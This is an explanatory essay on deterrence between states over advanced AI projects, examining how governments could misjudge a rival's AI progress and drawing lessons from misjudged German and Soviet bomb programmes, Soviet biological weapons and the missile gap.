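# Misperception, intelligence failure and false alarms in AI deterrence

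## AI deterrence and the two ways of misjudging a rival

Deterrence means discouraging an adversary from some action by threatening to make it fail or to inflict harm that outweighs the gain. The most familiar example is nuclear deterrence, in which a state that launches a nuclear attack can expect one in return. In AI deterrence, one state tries to keep another from completing a dangerous AI project by threatening to sabotage it, attack it or punish the government behind it. Such a project is probably secret and may not exist, so the state making the threat must first judge how far its rival has come. States have often misjudged one another's weapons programmes, overestimating some and underestimating others.

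Strategists worry most about superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. Many of them write instead about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an earlier stage at which AI matches humans across a wide range of tasks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives two reasons why a government might fear a rival's superintelligence. The first is that the rival might succeed and be the only state to control such a system. It could then speed up all its later weapons research, and might learn to find every enemy submarine and mobile missile launcher, or to shoot down whatever the enemy fired back. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this a "strategic monopoly". The second is that the rival might lose control of the system, which would endanger everybody. A government therefore has a motive to interfere whichever outcome it expects.

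The monopoly could also arrive quickly, because AI systems might take over AI research (recursive self-improvement). Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a system that does research at 100 times the human pace, copied 10,000 times. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year, and a small lead could become a very large one before anyone could respond.

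### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Their answer is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, states hold back from bidding for AI dominance because they expect rivals to sabotage any such project before it is finished. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. But under MAIM, rivals act first, against a project still in progress, rather than retaliating after an attack.

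Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of measures:

- Espionage comes first: intelligence agencies get into a developer's internal messages, its staff's devices and its buildings.
- Covert sabotage follows. Insiders tamper with training data or with the model itself, or hackers quietly spoil a training run so that the finished system disappoints. The authors' precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant.
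- Overt cyberattacks would hit the cooling systems of data centres or the power plants that feed them.
- Physical attack on the data centres or their power plants is the next step, though the authors think it probably unnecessary.
- At the top are wider hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

This kind of deterrence requires each side to see enough of the other's work to act in time. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is possible, citing the "relative ease" of spying on and sabotaging a rival's project. They say that at most companies, a single undisclosed flaw in the iPhone or the messaging program Slack would be enough to let a spy in. They doubt that a state could protect its project, since an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. They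 also want rivals to accept inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs consumer services. Critics dispute whether outsiders can see nearly this much.

The proposal is partly a forecast and partly a recommendation. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates the two in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* and breaks the forecast into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the challenger. The first is that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. The second is that this expectation leads China to take action that delays the American project by at least six months. The third is that the United States then backs down rather than risk a world war. Delaney puts the first claim at about 70% and each of the others, given the ones before it, at about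 60%, which gives roughly a 25% chance that MAIM correctly describes what would happen. These are one analyst's personal estimates, but the breakdown is useful because it shows that the forecast depends on what China expects. If Chinese leaders failed to anticipate an American superintelligence, it would not trigger this sequence.

### What governments have said

No government appears to have adopted MAIM as policy or openly threatened a rival's AI project. In recent American debate, the closest thing to either is advice from outside government. Jacob Stokes, a former White House official now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommended in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might step in to stop China from developing AGI. At an online event in September 2026, he added that the Defense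 Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action, up to strikes on data centres. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, replied that striking Chinese data centres over what they might or might not do in future would be extremely reckless and could start a war between two nuclear powers. Both remarks appear in 华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), a Chinese-language article that is hostile to the proposal but concedes that a think-tank report is not a decision of the US government.

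Official language has been milder. When the White House presented its "super intelligence" executive order in September 2026, the vice president argued for working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026). China's foreign ministry urged all parties to drop the "zero-sum mentality" (Xinhua, *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI*, 2026). The two countries' leaders also discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks.

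Washington and Beijing already publicly accuse each other of cyber operations. In August 2026, after American officials seized internet domains that they linked to Chinese state hackers, a Chinese spokesperson accused the United States of planting the means for future destructive attacks in China's critical infrastructure, as Feng (2026) reported in *China rejects US cyber smear*. Neither accusation concerned an AI project, but both fit Delaney's observation that states have come to treat cyberattacks as normal, whereas physical strikes on a rival's civilian AI work are far outside present practice.

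The public silence proves little about secret preparations, since a government planning covert sabotage would be unlikely to announce it, but it is evidence against MAIM already being in force. Hendrycks and colleagues say that each side's readiness to attack AI projects must be common knowledge for the threat to deter, and neither side has yet said what its limits are.

### False positives, false negatives and preventive strikes

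A government that watches a rival's AI work can misjudge how close the rival is to a dangerous capability in two ways. A false positive is judging that the rival is close when it is not, and a false negative is judging that it is not close when it is.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives a hypothetical example of each error. In the first, China stockpiles advanced chips for a nationwide cloud computing service, but the United States concludes that it is racing towards superintelligence. Officials in Washington set sabotage plans in motion, China retaliates, and the two countries escalate over a project that never existed. In the second, American spies overlook a powerful new model architecture, the underlying design of an AI system. Washington does nothing, and China reaches superintelligence first.

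The choice is hard because both mistakes could be ruinous. A government that suspects a breakthrough can wait for better information and risk learning the truth too late, or it can attack and risk escalation. If it acts on weaker evidence, it will miss fewer real breakthroughs but attack more harmless projects. How often a given standard of evidence would lead to a mistaken strike depends partly on how common dangerous projects are.

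A false alarm is a kind of false positive that comes from one warning signal, such as a faulty sensor reading or a misread event, and often leaves little time for checking. Misjudging Arnold's chip stockpile would not be a false alarm, because the mistake could build up over months of shipments and analysts would have time to look for other explanations.

A preventive strike aims to stop a threat that the attacker expects later, while a pre-emptive strike aims to get ahead of an attack that the attacker believes is imminent. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, draws this distinction in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He notes that pre-emptive war may be legal, while preventive war usually is not.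 He defines preventive attack broadly, to include cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination as well as missiles, and excludes only the tools of normal peaceful competition.

The sabotage in MAIM is preventive, since an unfinished AI system is not about to attack anyone. But one side's preventive plans can give the other a pre-emptive motive. Arnold describes a spiral in which each government expects its rival to attack if the rival believes that government is close to superintelligence, and concludes that it had better attack first. Governments can reason this way even if neither has a superintelligence or is near one.

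### What an observer has to estimate

To judge whether a rival's AI progress justifies a strike, a government has to make four separate estimates: what the rival's systems can do now, how fast they are improving, what the rival intends to do with them, and what they would actually allow it to do. Getting just one of these wrong can lead to a disastrous decision.

A rival's present AI capability is hard to measure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that AI "escapes easy counting". Analysts can photograph missiles and count them, but they have to infer a model's abilities from imprecise tests or from the equipment that trained it. An observer who sees a very large data centre might think the rival has a system it has not managed to build, and sabotage a project that is years from success. The same observer might underrate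 a modest-looking laboratory that has found a way to get more from fewer chips, as in Arnold's example of the overlooked architecture.

An agency can underestimate or overestimate how fast a rival is progressing. Suppose it correctly judges that the rival is two years from superintelligence at the current pace. If the rival then automates its research and progress becomes ten times faster, superintelligence is about ten weeks away. An agency that still assumed the old pace would schedule its next full review for after the breakthrough. An agency could also see AI systems writing much of a laboratory's code, wrongly conclude that runaway improvement had begun, and strike when the gains were about to level off. Delaney thinks a rival would probably have time to notice a transition lasting months or years, and that a sudden jump is possible but would be surprising, given how steady progress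 has been.

**Intentions.** The observers in the chip example may have counted the chips perfectly, but they mistake the chips' purpose, and more precise counting would not correct them. The United States faces this uncertainty now, because analysts doubt that China is racing to superintelligence at all. CNAS finds that AGI is rising among Beijing's priorities but is not yet the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley, and Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear set on such a race. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans build superintelligence first and then copy them, in which case attacking American laboratories would destroy what they hoped to copy. An American government that assumed a race could strike at a programme meant for factories and hospitals. If it assumed instead that China only wants useful applications, it might stop looking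 and miss a change in Beijing's aims.

Intentions also matter after a breakthrough. A leading state might have no plan to overthrow its rival's government, but Delaney argues that the rival would have trouble believing this, because earlier promises could hardly bind a state that had become too strong for anyone to constrain.

A government can be right that a rival is about to build a very powerful AI system and still be wrong about what that system would let the rival do. It may overestimate the danger. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI would not free a state from the fear of nuclear retaliation. A disarming first strike would have to work almost perfectly the first time, with no realistic rehearsal, against an enemy able to use decoys and move its launchers at random. Stokes argues that a state with AGI would still have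 to convert it into wealth or military power, and might fail. If they are right, a government that attacked to prevent world domination would have risked nuclear war over a danger that did not exist. Hendrycks and colleagues take the opposite view of the stakes, and no experiment can settle the matter in advance. A government may also underestimate the danger. Delaney points out that China could form an accurate picture of American AI development and still fail to foresee what it would lead to.

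The four estimates affect the two kinds of mistake differently. A cautious government would want all four to be alarming before it struck, although rapid progress can make up for a low starting level. Fear weakens this caution, because a government that thinks its survival is at stake may decide that it cannot wait for evidence about intentions. A single falsely reassuring estimate, however, may be enough to make a government miss a breakthrough.

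### Acting on beliefs

All four are judgements made by leaders and their advisers, and Mueller's main point in the RAND and Perry World House collection is that leaders act on these judgements whether or not they are true. Mueller warns that a state might attack to halt a rival's "real or imagined progress". The stability of deterrence depends less on how fast states are actually advancing towards AGI, or what reaching it would actually do, than on what decision-makers believe about both. Beliefs matter in the same way in the MAIM proposal, where Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state can expect to lose its project if any rival *believes* that the project poses an unacceptable risk.

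A state may attack a rival over an AI programme that does not exist, or fail to oppose one that does. Rendall and colleagues think the second error quite likely for now, because politicians with no experience of superintelligence tend to dismiss it as science fiction. They see some benefit in this, since leaders who do not believe in the threat have no reason to start a preventive war over it. They also warn that even groundless fears of a disarming first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

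Mueller advises whoever is ahead not to oversell what AGI would do for military power while the rival feels insecure. Governments have limited means to follow this advice, because companies and individuals trying to attract investors have strong reasons to oversell it, and their claims get more attention. Mueller also observes that deterrence between states usually holds and that leaders are reluctant to *knowingly* take large risks. However, a leader who wrongly believes that a rival is months from dominance may see a strike as the smaller risk.

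## Three misjudged weapons programmes: the German bomb, the Soviet bomb and Soviet biological weapons

American and British officials badly misjudged three secret weapons programmes. During the Second World War they wrongly believed that Germany was racing to build an atomic bomb (a false positive). They then expected the first Soviet atomic bomb years later than it came, and in the 1970s and 1980s they missed most of a very large Soviet biological weapons programme. The two Soviet cases were partial false negatives, since Western analysts suspected that both programmes existed but underestimated how advanced the bomb programme was and how large the biological one was.

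### The German bomb

The fear of a German bomb had some basis. Scientists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms that gives a bomb its energy, in 1938. According to HistoryNet, the Germans began uranium research two years before the Americans. They also quickly rebuilt a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, an ingredient for a nuclear reactor, after Allied commandos and bombers damaged it. These facts were evidence of a serious interest in atomic energy but not of a bomb programme, which Allied scientists at first inferred from their own work.

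Arthur Compton, who directed the atomic laboratory at the University of Chicago, argued in a memo of June 1942 that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the first American ones were due. The nuclear historian Alex Wellerstein quotes the memo in a blog post, *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (2015), and points out that Compton had no access to intelligence about Germany. The forecast rested entirely on mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival thinks and chooses as you would. It also helped Compton argue for speeding up the American project, which he wanted.

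Compton judged correctly what the Germans knew but was wrong about what they would do with it. In the same month, German physicists told Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, that building a bomb with the resources they had would take at least three to five years. Germany gave up on a weapon and kept a modest reactor research programme. Each side had judged the other by how hard it believed a bomb was to build. According to Wellerstein, the Germans thought it extremely unlikely that the Americans or anyone else would succeed.

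The Americans overestimated the German programme, and their fear of it peaked in mid-1942, just as the United States was moving from research to production in its own bomb programme, which became the Manhattan Project. Compton and other senior scientists, including Harold Urey, James Conant and Ernest Lawrence, used the German threat to argue for speed. It is impossible to say how many months this saved, because the Americans were also becoming convinced that a bomb was feasible, and that conviction was a large part of why they feared a German one.

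Better intelligence arrived in 1943. The British had a spy inside Germany, the chemist Paul Rosbaud, and found it suspiciously easy to keep track of Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German uranium work. They saw no sign of the huge factories that a bomb would need. By the end of the year they had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress, and they told the Americans.

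In January 1944 General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, agreed that a German atomic weapon was unlikely, but he refused to treat this as final while reports of German uranium stocks and early scientific interest remained unexplained. The British had failed to find a bomb project, but Groves wanted proof that none existed, and no amount of spying from a distance was likely to provide it.

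The proof came from Alsos, an American mission whose scientists and intelligence officers followed the invading armies into Europe to seize German laboratories, papers and researchers. The physicist Samuel Goudsmit was its scientific leader. Clues in France and the Netherlands pointed to the University of Strasbourg, where the Nazis had installed several leading scientists and ordered new equipment for nuclear research. The Alsos team entered the city in November 1944, shortly after Allied troops took it. The captured scientists would not talk, but they had left many papers behind. From these and other documents, laboratory visits, interviews and tests of river water for radioactivity, Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was not likely to have one soon.

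Even then, Groves was apparently not fully convinced until the spring of 1945, when the Allies had seized the German materials and the people who worked with them. The Manhattan Project did not slow down as the fear that had driven it faded. Wellerstein describes how its purpose gradually changed from deterring a German bomb to using an American one against Japan, which had no bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, once the supposed race was over.

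**Farm Hall.** From July 1945 the Allies held ten German nuclear physicists at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded their conversations. The archive German History in Documents and Images has published extracts as *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*. On 6 August, when the physicists heard that the United States had dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima, Heisenberg said he did not believe a word of it. Otto Hahn, one of the discoverers of fission, had thought a bomb impossible for another twenty years.

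After hearing the news, the German scientists compared the two programmes. The chemist Paul Harteck reckoned that the Americans had used a hundred times as many people. The Germans had considered one production scheme that would have needed 250 workmen, and they could not manage even that. Heisenberg said he had been convinced that the Germans could make a "uranium engine", meaning a reactor, but had never thought that they would make a bomb.

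The recordings are strong evidence about the size of the German effort, because the men were talking among themselves and were plainly surprised, but they are much weaker evidence about motives. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker suggested that the physicists had failed because they did not want to succeed. Erich Bagge, another of the physicists, privately called it absurd to say this of all of them. Walther Gerlach warned the others not to admit in front of the English that they had not tried hard enough. Heisenberg gave two accounts of what he had told Nazi officials in 1944 about the chance of an American bomb. In one he had ruled it out, and in the other he had called it entirely possible.

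Some of the physicists also assumed that a larger programme would have provoked an attack. Weizsäcker thought the Allies would have smashed the factories, and Harteck thought British agents would have killed the scientists. The extracts contain no evidence that this fear kept the German programme small. The Allies did sabotage the Norwegian heavy-water plant, to hinder a reactor programme that was nowhere near producing a weapon.

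### The Soviet bomb

After Hiroshima, the Americans wanted to know how long it would be before the Soviet Union had a bomb too. The historian Michael Gordin collected many of their guesses for the magazine Asterisk, in *How Long Until Armageddon?* The CIA's own historian Donald Steury traced the agency's estimates in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005). Converted into calendar years, some of the main forecasts were:

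| Date of forecast | Forecaster | First Soviet bomb expected |
|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | Groves, assuming a peacetime pace | 1952 to 1955 |
| October 1945 | Leo Szilard, physicist | 1951 |
| November 1945 | Groves, assuming complete secrecy | 1960 to 1965 |
| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1951 |
| October 1946 | US intelligence analysts | 1950 to 1953 |
| December 1947 | CIA | Doubtful before 1953 |
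| July 1948 | CIA | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

Groves knew more secrets than anyone else on this list and made the longest forecasts. A builder by profession, he doubted that a war-ravaged economy with what he considered poor engineers could build a whole nuclear industry. American industrialists encouraged this view. One of them, Rafferty, estimated that the Soviets would need ten years or more to build a plant like the one that had enriched American uranium. In June 1948 Groves said publicly that the Soviets would have needed at least a decade even if the United States had sent them the complete blueprints in 1945, as War on the Rocks recounts. But the first Soviet bomb used plutonium, which comes from reactors, so it did not depend on an enrichment plant.

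Groves also knew that an Anglo-American trust had secretly bought up 97% of the world's known uranium. Most of the physicists did not know this, but many had met their Soviet counterparts before the war and thought them able to do the science. Gordin does not think this contact made the physicists better judges of the whole problem, because the obstacles Groves stressed, uranium and heavy industry, slowed the Soviet programme most. But Groves had not foreseen Stalin's willingness to force an impoverished country to overcome them, however much its people suffered.

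Many of the forecasts also hid disagreements about whether "having the bomb" meant knowing how to build one, running a reactor, testing a device or holding a stockpile. People who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1948. Gordin thinks forecasting AGI is harder, because the Americans of the 1940s were watching a single rival and a technology they had already built.

**The uranium assumption.** The CIA's analysts could learn little from Soviet publications, and the United States had no agents of its own on Soviet territory. They estimated what the Soviet programme could do from its available resources, and used the Manhattan Project as a timetable. Uranium looked like the best resource to measure. The United States controlled nearly all the ore that was at least half uranium, while the Soviets often had to use ore that contained 1 or 2%. Prewar surveys suggested that they had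 little even of that. But by 1946 they were mining usable deposits in the Urals that the analysts had no direct evidence of.

They did have an important clue. In December 1946 an engineer reported that a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was making very pure calcium and sending it to the Soviet Union. Within weeks the reported shipments had reached 30 tons a month, while the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. The only use for that much pure calcium was extracting uranium metal from ore. In 1947 shipping papers showed wagonloads leaving for a uranium plant near Moscow where captured German specialists worked, and wartime aerial photographs supported the engineer's production figures.

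On these figures, the Soviets could have been making as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts noticed that this implied two large plutonium reactors, but they also calculated that Soviet ore reserves could not support such a project. They trusted the reserves figure, which looked more scientific than the spies' reports but was older and less direct. Steury reports that a CIA scientist of the time blamed hubris, and suggests that analysts trained in physics and engineering may have been uneasy with information from spies.

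The worst case in the same report of June 1947 was that the Soviets had already reached the point the Americans had reached in December 1942 and would continue at the American pace, in which case they could have a bomb in January 1950. The Soviets tested their first bomb only four months before that date. In the year after the report, the CIA moved its best guess later, to 1953. In the summer of 1948 it raised its estimate of Soviet uranium reserves and told President Truman that the Soviets could build more bombs than it had thought, but it did not change the date it expected for the first one (*Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, 1948).

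Soviet agents had obtained detailed information from inside the Manhattan Project. The best known was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, where Groves's security staff had read mail and listened to telephone calls without catching any spies. In a 2009 collection of declassified documents, William Burr, a nuclear historian at the National Security Archive in Washington, cites David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) and estimates that spying saved the Soviets a year or two. The CIA did not account for the spying in its estimates. As late as July 1950, months after Fuchs had confessed, its analysts believed that the Soviets had not benefited from penetrating the Manhattan Project.

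Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee made a smaller error in the same direction. It forecast a Soviet bomb by January 1951, also relying mainly on the supposed shortage of uranium. Michael Goodman's *Spying on the Nuclear Bear* (2007) gives a fuller history of the two countries' joint work on Soviet nuclear intelligence.

**Detection.** Some officials had wanted to be able to detect a foreign test regardless of the forecasts. Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, wanted to avoid an "atomic Pearl Harbor", and by spring 1949 the Air Force was routinely sampling the air over the northern Pacific. On 3 September a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive dust on its filters. This was the detection system's 112th alert. Natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111, so the Air Force had good reason to check this one.

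It sent up more planes and gave samples to two laboratories, the private company Tracerlab and Los Alamos. Both found debris from recent nuclear fission. The British collected more of the dust north of Scotland, and the US Navy found traces in rainwater. Weather experts traced the winds back to an explosion in late August, and chemical analysis showed that the bomb had contained plutonium. These findings came from different teams and several kinds of sample, and none depended on anyone's opinion of Soviet industry.

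The CIA's analysts kept repeating the old forecast. On 9 September the agency's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Truman of abnormal radioactivity over the northern Pacific and gave an atomic explosion in Asia as the first hypothesis, History News Network reported. Eleven days later the agency issued Intelligence Memorandum 225, which it reprinted in a 1994 collection of its early documents. The analysts again gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. They thought the Soviets were probably still designing or building their plutonium production reactors. The bomb had exploded three weeks earlier, and Air Force scientists had already identified it. Burr attributes the mistake to how little contact these analysts had with scientific intelligence.

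Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September. In a revised memorandum of 25 October, *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949), the CIA acknowledged the contrast with its July forecast. It reasoned backwards from the explosion that the Soviets must have had a production reactor running since about October 1948 to make enough plutonium.

Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee that the agency had been wrong by only "a few months", which was true of the earliest date it had given. The committee's chairman then read out the date it had called most probable, which was wrong by nearly four years. The distinction matters in AI deterrence too, because a government that planned around the most probable date would have been surprised even though its analysts had said an earlier one was possible.

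Burr describes the surprise Soviet test as one of the reasons for NSC 68, an April 1950 government report that called for massive military spending, and argues that having the bomb made Stalin more willing to support North Korea's invasion of the South. Air sampling had confirmed that the Soviet Union had a bomb, but it could do so only after the Soviets had exploded one.

### Soviet biological weapons

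A biological weapons programme is harder to detect than a nuclear one, because it needs no test that spreads radioactive dust over long distances and most of its equipment also has peaceful uses. In an estimate from the early 1950s, the CIA had no information on whether the Soviet Union was producing or stockpiling biological agents, but judged that it could probably mass-produce them if it wanted to. For decades, Western governments knew much more about Soviet capabilities than about the work actually under way.

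In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons but has no system of inspection. It then expanded its weapons programme, as Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). In 1974 the government set up Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to belong to the civilian microbiological industry. Biopreparat did develop vaccines and other medical products, which gave it a plausible reason to employ microbiologists, buy fermentation tanks and build secure laboratories. With military funding, it also secretly developed weapons from plague, anthrax, smallpox and other diseases.

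The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, and several layers of secrecy protected it. Outsiders heard only of civilian research, and many employees who knew that some of the work was secret believed it was meant to defend against foreign germ weapons. The Soviets also kept factories ready to switch to weapons production if war threatened, so they did not need a large stockpile of every agent. In satellite images, these factories looked much like pharmaceutical plants when idle.

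American analysts had long been suspicious of several military sites, and in 1984 the Reagan administration publicly accused the Soviet Union of keeping an offensive programme in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. But the analysts had not understood Biopreparat's central role or the scale of its work.

The best early clue to the Soviet biological weapons programme was an outbreak of anthrax in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, in April 1979. At least 66 people died. The city had a military microbiology laboratory, known as Compound 19, and in 1980 the United States suggested that anthrax had leaked from it. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat sold on the black market. This was possible, because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock, and outsiders could not examine the victims to test the explanation.

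The argument lasted more than a decade. People kept falling ill for about six weeks, which seemed to fit a supply of bad meat better than a single cloud of spores. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented their account in the United States, and several American scientists found it plausible, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long studied biological weapons. The American government had also lost credibility by claiming that Soviet allies were spraying a toxic "yellow rain" in South-East Asia. Meselson and others had argued, with strong evidence, that the yellow spots were bee droppings.

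Evidence from inside Sverdlovsk showed that the spores had come from the military compound. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had hidden tissue samples and notes from their autopsies when the KGB confiscated the hospital's records. In 1993 they and their colleagues published findings showing that 42 victims had inhaled the spores. Meselson and a team of researchers went to the city and worked out where the victims had been during the day. Their 1994 article in *Science* showed that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the compound on 2 April 1979. Animals had died in villages further along the same line. The researchers also found that people could fall ill several weeks after inhaling spores, which removed the main medical argument for blaming bad meat.

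This proved that a military laboratory had released anthrax, but it would not have exposed Biopreparat on its own, because Compound 19 belonged to the Ministry of Defence.

The larger programme came to light when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris in October 1989. He told British intelligence that Biopreparat was a weapons organisation, described its network of institutes, and said that its scientists were working on antibiotic-resistant plague. Western analysts, who had been looking mainly at military sites, learned that much of the work was going on in institutes they had thought were civilian.

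A defector can exaggerate or lie, so Britain and the United States looked for confirmation. They confronted Soviet officials in 1990, and in January 1991 British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts insisted that the work was defensive and concealed some things, but the visitors saw equipment and laboratories that were hard to explain as defensive. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and said that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States that year and gave a second insider's account.

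Insiders settled the main question nearly two decades after the Soviet Union signed the convention, and visits and official admissions then supported their accounts. But Russia has never let foreign inspectors into its military biological laboratories, and Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not establish how much of the old programme survived there.

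## The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

Between 1957 and 1961, many American officials believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States, perhaps enough to destroy American bombers on the ground. They called this the "missile gap". The Soviet missile programme was real, but the large force they expected did not exist, so the missile gap was a false positive.

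The missile gap followed a similar mistake about aircraft, the "bomber gap". At a Moscow air display in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 Bison heavy bombers, and Air Force intelligence assumed that about twice as many existed. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the Soviets had apparently flown the same ten planes past in different formations. Air Force analysts also used the Bison factory's floor space to estimate how many planes it could build, assumed that the Soviets would add a second factory, and forecast about 500 bombers by the early 1960s. CIA economists then studied the tail numbers on photographed Bisons. They found numbers ending in 10 to 14 and 20 to 24 but none ending in 15 to 19, which suggested that the factory built planes in batches of five, not the ten the Air Force had assumed. *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, by the former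 CIA analyst Raymond Garthoff, puts the highest forecasts at 700 to 800 heavy bombers and the number fielded at no more than 150, plus about 50 tankers.

### The estimates

The Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. The journalist Fred Kaplan writes that Air Force intelligence then essentially replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" in its forecast and kept the number 500. His chapter is reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the missile gap.

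The US intelligence agencies gave their joint view in National Intelligence Estimates, formal judgements that also record dissents. The main forecasts were:

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs ready for use |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 between mid-1960 and mid-1962 |
| August 1958 | 500 in 1961, or 1962 at the latest |
| February 1960 | 35 in mid-1960, 140 to 200 in mid-1961 |
| August 1960 | In mid-1961: 50 (Army and Navy), 150 (CIA) or 200 (Air Force) |
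| June 1961 | 50 to 100 in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 at present |

Later CIA analysis found that the Soviets had 4 launchers in mid-1961, 38 in mid-1962 and 91 in mid-1963.

The figure of 500 measured what Soviet industry might manage. The CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) said that the number was chosen arbitrarily to define a "substantial" force. The August 1958 estimate, which the State Department has published as *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, said in a footnote that such numbers were not a forecast of what the Soviets would need or have. It also said that the agencies had no direct evidence of preparations to produce or deploy ICBMs. But both estimates said that the Soviets wanted a large force as soon as possible, so a reader could easily take the figure for a prediction.

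Analysts then estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could make. As with the bombers, they measured floor space, this time partly from photographs taken by the U-2 spy plane. They assumed that production would speed up as workers gained experience and that more factories would start making missiles. In the February 1960 estimate, the lower forecasts matched the output of one factory and the higher ones matched the output of two.

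American intelligence agencies also asked how many missiles Soviet planners would want. The February 1960 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, calculated that 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 could severely damage American bomber bases and unprotected missile sites. It reported no sign of the crash programme needed to deploy that many by then. By August the agencies had concluded, in *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, that such calculations depended too heavily on assumptions to reveal Soviet goals.

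The U-2 could not supply the missing evidence. It made only 24 flights over the Soviet Union and missed most of the areas where missiles might be. President Eisenhower also stopped the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, when the Soviets were protesting against them and some of his officials hoped for an arms control agreement.

### Why the agencies disagreed

By the summer of 1958 the CIA had counted only six Soviet ICBM tests, and then the testing paused. CIA, Army and Navy analysts thought the Soviets had run into technical problems. The Air Force thought there were no such problems and that the Soviets were already deploying the missile.

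Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas ICBM, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet ICBM tests. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, had an Air Force colonel investigate. The colonel found nothing to support the claim, and his committee suggested that Lanphier's sources had included tests of shorter-range missiles.

In early 1960 a working group from several agencies reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range at Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan. This baffled CIA analysts because, judging from American contractors' experience, a force of 500 missiles would need up to half a million construction workers, and so much building should have left signs. The Air Force replied that the United States had not looked in the right places. Intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers,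 claimed that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries. The Army's intelligence chief objected, in a footnote to the August 1960 estimate, that the lack of evidence was itself significant and that dismissing it led to overestimates.

Each service's estimate of the Soviet missile force suited its budget. A large force justified more American bombers and missiles, which the Air Force would operate, while a small one left more money for the Army and Navy. But budgets explain only part of the error, because the CIA did not buy missiles and still forecast 150 Soviet ones for mid-1961, as it recalled in *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). Garthoff also blames analysts' habit of leaning towards the worst plausible case. They thought that underestimating the Soviets could bring defeat, while overestimating them would only mean spending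 too much on defence.

The Army and Navy came closest to the truth, but not always for good reasons. Kaplan says that Keith Brewer, a senior naval intelligence official, had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had exploded an atomic bomb. His low opinion of Soviet science had misled him about the bomb, but it made his missile forecast more accurate.

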